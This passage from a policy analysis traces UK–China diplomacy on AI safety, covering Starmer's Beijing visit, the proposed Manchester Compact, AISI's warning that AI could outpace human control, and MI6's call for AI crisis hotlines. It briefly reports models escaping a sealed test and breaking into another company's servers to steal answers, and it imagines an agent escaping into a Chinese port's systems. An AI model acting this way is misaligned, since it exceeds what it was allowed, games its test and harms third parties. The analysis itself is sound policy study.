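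Ministers' plans for AI concerned allies and British industry. They wanted more computing power in Britain, faster adoption of AI and a better understanding of its security risks, with AISI as a "central plank". Britain would get some technologies through agreements with like-minded countries, "particularly the US". Elsewhere, ministers predicted that safety standards would struggle to keep up with innovation, and that states might more often work with others "with different values where mutual interests are identified". That reasoning would support an agreement with China on AI accidents, but ministers did not propose one.

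### The collapse of the spying case

On 15 September 2025, weeks before the trial was due to start, prosecutors dropped the case against the two men whose arrests had caused the row of 2023. Both had always denied the charges. Prosecutors had brought the case under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which made it a crime to pass on information useful to an "enemy". A court had since ruled, in a different spying case, that an enemy could include a country that threatened Britain's national security at the time of the offence. Stephen Parkinson, the director of public prosecutions, said his staff had spent months asking the government for evidence that China met this test, and had not received enough.

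The government's main witness was Matthew Collins, the deputy national security adviser. In statements that Starmer published in October, Collins described large-scale Chinese espionage against Britain, but prosecutors thought this fell short of calling China a threat to national security. Starmer argued that the evidence had to reflect the policy of the Conservative government in office when the alleged offences took place, which had called China a "challenge". Conservatives replied that their ministers and the intelligence agencies had often described Chinese threats. Some accused Labour of letting the case fail for the sake of relations with Beijing. Parliament's joint committee on national security later criticised the government's handling of the case, but did not find evidence of a coordinated attempt to stop the prosecution.

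For diplomatic reasons, both parties had avoided calling China a threat. Lammy's audit had described a "full spectrum of threats" from China without applying the label to the country itself. This wording let ministers warn about Chinese spying and still visit Beijing, but a criminal court needed a more definite answer on whether China was a threat.

Labelling China a threat would have settled very little about AI, because a government that considers another state a threat still needs to distinguish that state's accidents from its attacks.

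Ministers kept travelling to Beijing after the collapse, but faced more hostile questions about the visits. On 2 December MPs pressed Yvette Cooper, who had replaced Lammy as foreign secretary in September, about China's plan to build a large new embassy in London. According to Westminster Brief, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson recalled that the security minister had told the Commons two weeks earlier about sustained Chinese efforts to infiltrate Parliament. The government answered that failing to engage with China on both security and the economy would be "letting the country down".

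Ministers approved the embassy in January 2026, shortly before Starmer left for Beijing. In the Lords, the Conservative Lord True complained that China had "already gained the prize" before Starmer boarded the plane, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Purvis asked about reports that the visit had depended on the approval. Baroness Smith, the leader of the Lords, answered that ministers had to decide on planning grounds. She added that the security services saw "clear security advantages" in bringing seven Chinese diplomatic sites together (Parallel Parliament, *China and Japan*, 2026).

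### Science talks without AI

Two months after the case collapsed, Lord Vallance, the science minister, went to Beijing for talks on research. According to PoliticsHome's *UK And China Set To Hold Talks On Science In Beijing*, the two governments had last held such talks in 2021, by video, and had not held them in person since 2018. The UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025) describes the 11 November meeting as part of a longstanding forum for reviewing joint research priorities.

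Vallance wanted to deepen work in environmental science, planetary science and astronomy, agriculture, and health. Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets ‘mutually beneficial’ research with China trip* reported the visit alongside the spying case and claims of Chinese interference on British campuses. The UK government promised in *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China* that national security would "continue to be prioritised".

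The most likely reason AI was left off the list is that it was too sensitive. Ministers could defend joint research on crops or disease to a suspicious Parliament much more easily than joint research on AI. They may also have thought AI belonged in the separate dialogue between officials. Neither reason applies very well to AI safety research intended for publication. A few months earlier, a Chinese university could have applied for a British grant for that kind of work under the rules of AISI's Alignment Project.

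### Starmer's visit to Beijing

Starmer travelled with representatives of nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations, and met Xi and Li Qiang on 29 January 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.K. Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2026) that Xi proposed "joint research and commercial application in artificial intelligence", life sciences and clean energy. The UK government said in its account that the two leaders would cooperate on "areas of mutual interest", and did not mention AI.

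The accounts of the meeting with Li differ in the same way. Xinhua's *China, Britain should make better use of complementary advantages* (2026) reports that Li listed AI among the emerging industries in which the countries should work together, alongside advanced manufacturing and modern shipping services. The UK government's *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026) names climate change as a global challenge for the two countries but does not mention AI. The China-Britain Business Council's report of the meeting (CBBC, 2026) cites Xinhua for its mention of AI.

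Chinese officials therefore raised AI with Starmer at least twice, both times as a business opportunity. British officials had said more about AI safety in October 2024, when they listed "the safe use of AI" among the subjects of Lammy's talks with Wang Yi.

The UK government's *Prime Minister unlocks new opportunities for British businesses in China* lists ten agreements on subjects such as organised crime, trade in services, food safety, vocational training and health, but none on AI. Zhang's China Daily article, *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (2026), counted 12 documents between the governments and did not mention AI. Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked Kyle and Cooper for the texts on 2 February. His letter, published as the committee's *Outcomes of the Prime Minister’s Visit to China* (2026), cited a Politico report that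 neither government planned to publish them in full. One of the texts could contain a clause on AI, but ministers would have had little reason to hide it among agreements on sport and quarantine.

The results most relevant to AI safety concerned security in general. Starmer told MPs that the two sides had discussed strategic stability, meaning how to keep nuclear powers from being drawn into war, and had agreed to "intensify dialogue on cyber issues". He said they had also opened a direct channel for Britain to raise national security concerns at the top of the Chinese system. Zhang reported that the two sides would resume a high-level security dialogue. Officials could use any of these to discuss a cyberattack by an AI agent, but neither government said they would. In his statement to MPs, Starmer also named technology as a field for closer work with Japan.

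Ministers judged the visit mainly by its commercial results. The UK government's *Billions in exports and investment deals secured* lists £2.2 billion in export deals, lower Chinese tariffs on whisky, and new shops for Pop Mart, the maker of Labubu dolls.

Kyle, who had renamed AISI while technology secretary, was by now business secretary. He had held trade talks in Beijing in September 2025, where the two sides set up working arrangements on the World Trade Organization and health innovation, according to the UK government's *Secretary of State for Business and Trade visit to China factsheet*. When he welcomed a Chinese delegation to London in July 2026, he called the next day's talks the third major meeting between the governments in less than a year (UK government, *Trade Secretary speech at UK China JETCO*).

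### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, probably to be based in the city. CGTN's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) presented it as a response to developing countries that wanted better access to AI. Reeves had welcomed the conference that January, but this did not commit Britain to any proposal China made there.

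Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos among the signatories. Britain does not appear to have signed. The members' stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative.

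In his speech there, Xi said AI should remain under human control, and he warned against stretching the idea of national security, much as Zheng had in London. Chatham House saw WAICO mainly as an attempt to counterbalance the United States in setting the rules for AI. It thought Beijing and Washington were both focusing on who may have AI models and paying too little attention to what the models can do.

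Britain said almost nothing publicly in response. On 23 June, three weeks before the signing, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that Britain worked on AI through the summit series, the G7, the UN and partnerships with other countries' AI security institutes. She did not mention WAICO. Lord Brooke, a Labour peer, then suggested that any international agreement would depend on China being willing to join, and asked what the government meant by British sovereignty in AI. Lloyd answered the sovereignty question by describing new computing capacity and investment funds, but did not respond to the point about China. UK Parliament (2026) lists a Lords question on 22 July about Xi's call for "extensive international cooperation" on AI.

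Britain had good reasons to stay out of WAICO. AISI depended on American companies for early access to their models, and Washington was treating membership as a test of loyalty. By August the organisation had 38 members, and American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. WAICO had also only just been founded, so British experts would have had little to do there at first. But staying out did not prevent Britain from making its own proposal to China on AI safety.

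### Caution, or no plan

Defenders of Labour's approach would say that Britain was keeping channels open and protecting its technology. Brown (2026), in *Critics of Keir Starmer's trip to China*, recalled a European journalist laughing at the idea that a prime minister should have to justify going to Beijing. Starmer told MPs that Britain could "do two things at once", meaning it could protect itself and find ways to cooperate. Much of what happened fits this account. Officials discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts, ministers revived talks on security, and Vallance chose lower-risk fields of research. Britain also had no obvious reason to accept Xi's offer of joint commercial work on AI, which could have helped Chinese companies compete.

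Critics could answer that Labour wanted trade and had no plan for the AI risks the two countries share. Caution explains why Britain did not take up Xi's offer, but it does not explain the lack of a public counter-offer on safety, such as an agreement on what counts as a serious AI incident and whom to call about one.

The need for such an agreement became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. Both companies are American, so they could resolve the matter between themselves. If the models had broken into a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have had to determine whether the breach was an accident or an American attack. Britain could face the same problem, as the incident in AISI's own cyber test that year had shown.

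Labour may have raised AI safety with Beijing in private, since governments do not usually publish everything they say about security. Ministers may also have decided that announcing an AI agreement with China soon after the spying case would do them more political harm at home than the agreement was worth. China did not press them either, since Xi and Li talked to Starmer about AI as an industry.

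Even so, the critics' explanation fits the public evidence on AI better. Ministers were specific about what they wanted from Beijing on other issues, including the tariff on whisky and the supply of engines for smugglers' boats. They set out nothing comparable on AI safety, although the officials who could have drafted it had already met their Chinese counterparts in May 2025.

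## The Burnham government's G20 plan and the call for hotlines, September to December 2026

Ministers eventually proposed an AI safety plan that China could join, but they addressed it to the G20 rather than to Beijing. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, spoke about AI at the UN in September. On 30 November he said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the Manchester Compact, an international agreement on AI safety. Five days later Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for AI crisis hotlines with China.

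The G20 brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. China is a member, so Burnham did not have to decide, as Sunak had, whether to invite it. He also had less control over which other countries would take part. Nine of the ten countries that agreed on testing at Bletchley belong to the G20 (Singapore does not), but so do India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Russia. G20 leaders normally adopt statements by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a statement.

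Russia may be a harder partner than China. It did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, and Metreweli spent much of her December speech on its war in Ukraine. China, Russia and Indonesia have all joined WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation that American officials wanted other countries to avoid. Britain therefore needs a text that governments on both sides of that dispute can accept. Such an agreement would cover the home countries of nearly all the leading developers, unlike the Bletchley testing agreement.

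### AISI's letter of 29 November

Burnham based his case on a four-page letter from AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, which he asked them to publish. The letter was about AI companies' growing use of their own models to build the next ones. The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

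The two directors believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". This could happen, for example, if models designed and trained their successors faster than developers and outside testers could find out what each new model can do and where its safeguards fail. The directors also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

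AISI's directors were forecasting the near future and did not claim that any company had already lost control of its models. Their warning was still much stronger than the one governments had agreed on at Bletchley. It also gave Britain a reason to care about safety at Chinese companies as well as American ones. If American developers are close to automating their research, Chinese developers may be only months behind, and British testers see much less of what happens in Chinese labs.

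### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham presented his plan to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

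Human control is probably the easiest of these for China to accept. China called for it in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and Xi repeated the idea in Shanghai in July 2026. Agreement on this would have some value, but a government would find it hard to show that its companies had kept control.

Independent checks would be much harder. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which supported outside evaluations of frontier models. A compact could let each country choose its own experts. China might then nominate the Shanghai AI Laboratory or another Chinese body, and British officials would have to decide whether a body linked to the Chinese government counts as independent. China could raise the same question about AISI, which is part of a British government department.

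Incident reporting falls somewhere in between. Beijing could tell other governments about an accident in confidence, but Burnham wants developers to inform the public too. A Chinese company that publicly described a serious failure might embarrass the officials who had approved its product. Britain might have to choose between making reports public and having China take part.

Keeping AI from bad actors is controversial when applied to open-weight models, because developers cannot choose who uses them. China's leading developers release many of their models this way. No 10 did not explain how strictly it meant this guardrail. A strict version would restrict the way many Chinese companies release their products, but if developers need only take reasonable care, China could sign and change very little.

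The government also did not say in the announcement whether the Compact would be binding, who would monitor it, or what would happen if a country broke its terms. Some answers may come from AISI, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Bucknall and colleagues thought standards were the safest area for rivals to work on together, so AISI's draft could give British and Chinese experts something concrete to discuss.

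The plan's timing is a problem. According to The Straits Times, Burnham wanted agreement during Britain's presidency but admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If AISI's directors are right about the pace of progress, AI developers could have automated much more of their research by then. Ministers could try to agree smaller measures earlier in the year, such as a common form for reporting incidents, for the leaders to endorse at the summit.

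The G20 plan also affects British legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will pursue international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. A shared standard would reduce companies' incentive to move to a country with weaker rules. But if Britain waits for one, a refusal by the US or China could delay British legislation that needs neither country's consent. Labour said in 2024 that it would make testing by AISI compulsory, and it could still do that for companies operating in Britain without a G20 deal.

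### What Burnham has said about China

The Prime Minister's Office did not mention China in its announcement of 30 November. Burnham called on "nations" to come together and offered AISI's expertise to "other countries". The office described his conversations with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and said he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI, but it did not list any call to a Chinese company.

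Sunak had argued openly for inviting China because the invitation was his decision. Burnham could include China in the negotiations without mentioning it in his announcement. That spared him an argument with MPs who still remembered the spying case, but Beijing learned little about what Britain was offering.

In February 2025 Kyle had promised to share AISI's research with allies. Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise to "other countries" was broader. It was more likely meant to help governments without a testing body of their own, though read literally it could cover teaching Chinese testers some of AISI's methods.

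Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He was probably contrasting governments with technology companies, since he was pressing the companies to be more open. Chinese diplomats might still notice the word "elected". If Britain put it into the Compact, they would object to it, much as they presumably objected to "democratic values" in the Seoul leaders' declaration.

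### Metreweli's speech in Doha

Metreweli was much more direct when she spoke on 5 December at the Doha Forum, an annual foreign policy conference in Qatar. It was her second public speech since she became chief, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). She had previously held the post known as "Q", running MI6's technology and innovation work.

In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) began with the growing number of hostile acts that fall short of war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. She said that in a war, everyone knows they are at war and armed forces have doctrines to guide them, but states have no established norms for these lesser attacks. A government may therefore misjudge whether to retaliate and how strongly. She warned of growing risks of "misunderstanding, miscalculation and escalation", and said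 that with autonomous tools added, "we may face unprecedented danger".

That is a strong argument for talking to China about AI because it does not depend on China being friendly. Ministers had made half of it in their security strategies of 2023 and 2025, but Metreweli applied it to AI, which they had not done, and named China.

Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) reports that MI6's chief wanted Britain and China to cooperate on emergency hotlines, incident reporting and model safety testing. She said the two countries did not need to agree on everything, but "we can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting". She also said China still posed a security challenge for Britain. She pointed out that an AI system released in one country can quickly reach users in others, and recalled that Britain and China had both backed the Bletchley Declaration.

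Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, reports that the MI6 chief asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let outside experts test their models before release, warning that "released models cannot be recalled". This would be a bigger change for Chinese companies than for American ones, at least where the outside testers are from AISI.

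She did not explain who would test a model in Shanghai. A Chinese company would have reason to refuse AISI, which works with a British defence laboratory and publishes joint assessments with the American government. The company could more easily admit Chinese testers and give AISI a summary of their methods and results. AISI would have much less access than it has to American models, but Britain would learn more than it does now.

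Even a government hostile to Britain could fear the dangers Metreweli described. MI6 is tracking whether AI could speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, and whether it could help people attack national infrastructure or break the cryptography that protects the economy. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) says she is concerned about rogue actors. Criminals could also attack China's banks and power stations.

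Metreweli also spoke of the value of "quiet channels" through which MI6 engages adversaries, who she said were often just as concerned about how the world was changing. She did not name these adversaries, so the remark does not show that MI6 and Chinese intelligence were already talking about AI. But it makes her proposal look less like a departure from her service's normal work, since intelligence officers are used to speaking to people they do not trust.

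Metreweli's speech shows that at least one of Britain's security agencies supports contact with China on AI accidents. This matters politically because the agencies' warnings have been critics' best evidence against any contact. The speech was not a government offer, however. The Foreign Office published the transcript, and ministers presumably knew what she would say, but she announced no agreement or timetable.

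### How a hotline and an incident report would work

A hotline is for the first hours of a crisis, when neither government knows everything and one may be about to retaliate. Incident reports come later and help others avoid the same accident. Europeans TODAY also distinguishes a hotline from a test, which can find a weakness before the public encounters it.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a British company's test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see a skilled attack from British IP addresses. Without a hotline, Chinese officials might spend days deciding whether a British intelligence agency was responsible, and might order an attack in return.

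With a hotline, a duty officer in London could message a named office in Beijing as soon as the company raised the alarm. The message would give the time the agent escaped, the internet addresses it was using, what the company had done to stop it, and a contact. Chinese engineers could block those addresses at once. The British side would not have to reveal how the model worked or which safeguard had failed.

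A state that had launched a deliberate attack could also call and claim it was an accident, so a good message has to contain details the other side can check. Beijing would have more reason to believe the British account if the port's own records showed activity from the listed addresses starting at the stated time and stopping when the company said it had shut the agent down. This would not be proof, because a clever attacker could arrange the same evidence, but an attacker who wanted to stay in the network would lose a good deal by handing over its addresses.

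The two governments would need to decide in advance who staffs the line at night, which incidents are serious enough to justify using it, and how each side confirms that a message is genuine. They would probably want the line to carry text rather than speech. The line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and left less room for misunderstanding.

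The British government would also need the company involved to report an accident quickly. The Prime Minister's Office says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, and would extend to data centres. It does not list AI developers as such. A company whose agent had attacked somebody else's computers might therefore have no clear duty to tell the government, and even 24 hours would be slow if the agent were still active.

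The incident report could follow weeks later. It would explain what the developer was trying to do, how the agent escaped, what damage it caused and how the developer fixed the fault. AISI already publishes some accounts of this kind, as it did after agents in its own cyber test acted against real organisations. But there is no agreed format yet, and no Chinese office that sends reports back. If both sides used the same categories, their experts could notice that two companies had suffered the same kind of failure, which neither company might recognise from its own case.

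Some of what a UK-China hotline would need may already exist. Reeves agreed a channel of communication on AI in January 2025, and a year later Starmer agreed a direct channel in Beijing for raising national security concerns. Neither government has described either as a round-the-clock line for AI incidents. Britain could propose adding that function to an existing channel, which might attract less attention from critics in both countries than a new negotiation would.

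A hotline also fails if the other side chooses not to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, just when talking would have been most useful. China could do the same to Britain. Regular test messages and a rule requiring at least an acknowledgement would help a little, but no technical design can force a government to reply.

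### Chinese hacking and Beijing's complaint about trust

Metreweli made her proposal while Britain was publicly accusing China over cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre had given an assessment of Chinese use of AI for hacking. Beijing replied on 4 November that such claims damage trust.

Either government could also see this dispute as a reason not to have a hotline. British critics can ask why anyone would discuss weaknesses in AI systems with a state whose hackers might exploit them. Chinese officials can ask why they should report their accidents to a government that is likely to call them attacks. Both concerns are reasonable and are good arguments for limiting what goes into a message, but they are weaker arguments against having a hotline at all, because two governments that trusted each other would have less need of one.

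The hacking does make accidents harder to recognise. If Chinese state hackers regularly use AI agents against British targets, investigators who find a Chinese agent in a British network will suspect another operation. Beijing could deny responsibility, as governments usually do, whether or not it had sent the agent. The hotline would be useful only if Chinese officials had a record of sometimes admitting to embarrassing accidents, which would make an admission credible. Building that record would take years, and both sides would have to start with minor cases.

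Pressure to tell the cases apart is growing. Burnham told MPs that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The week before he spoke, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigations were continuing and No 10 did not say who was responsible. The National Cyber Security Centre has advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times.

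Beijing could also suspend the hotline to punish Britain for its accusations. In July 2024 it broke off nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Any British agreement would be more durable if it required the line to stay open during disputes about other subjects, including hacking. China might not accept such a clause, because China would be giving up a way of applying pressure.

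### Washington, Beijing and Britain's part

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control of AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. Neither country's support is certain, and what would satisfy one may put off the other.

President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Earlier that month, he had said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Burnham's use of the word "guardrails" may therefore help a little. Agreement on the substance is harder, because the US government could see independent checks on developers as regulation, especially if an international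 body carried them out.

China still wants wider access to AI, a larger role for the UN and an end to American chip controls. Britain could seek China's support by adding favourable language on access, as France did in Paris, but this might lose it American support. Without that language, Britain would have little else to offer China.

The other members could go ahead without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a G20 declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. But a frontier AI agreement without the United States would be a poor result, since most of the leading developers are American. Britain would also be reluctant to risk AISI's access to those companies.

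The United States and China have been holding their own talks on an AI alert system, without Britain. Successful talks would reduce some of the danger to Britain too, because most of the companies whose agents might cause a serious accident are in those two countries. They could also make the Manchester Compact easier to agree if Washington and Beijing settled on definitions that the rest of the G20 could adopt.

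The drawback for Britain is that it would depend on one of them to pass on a warning. American officials would probably tell their British counterparts about an incident that affected Britain, but perhaps not quickly, and they might leave out details that embarrassed an American company. If an agent from Google DeepMind or from one of AISI's own tests broke into a Chinese network, American officials could not speak for Britain, so Beijing would need to hear from the British government.

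Metreweli's hotline is more modest than the Compact and would need only two governments to agree. American objections could still make British ministers hesitate, though a separate British line would have a precedent. Britain set up its own direct link with Moscow in 1967, four years after the United States did.
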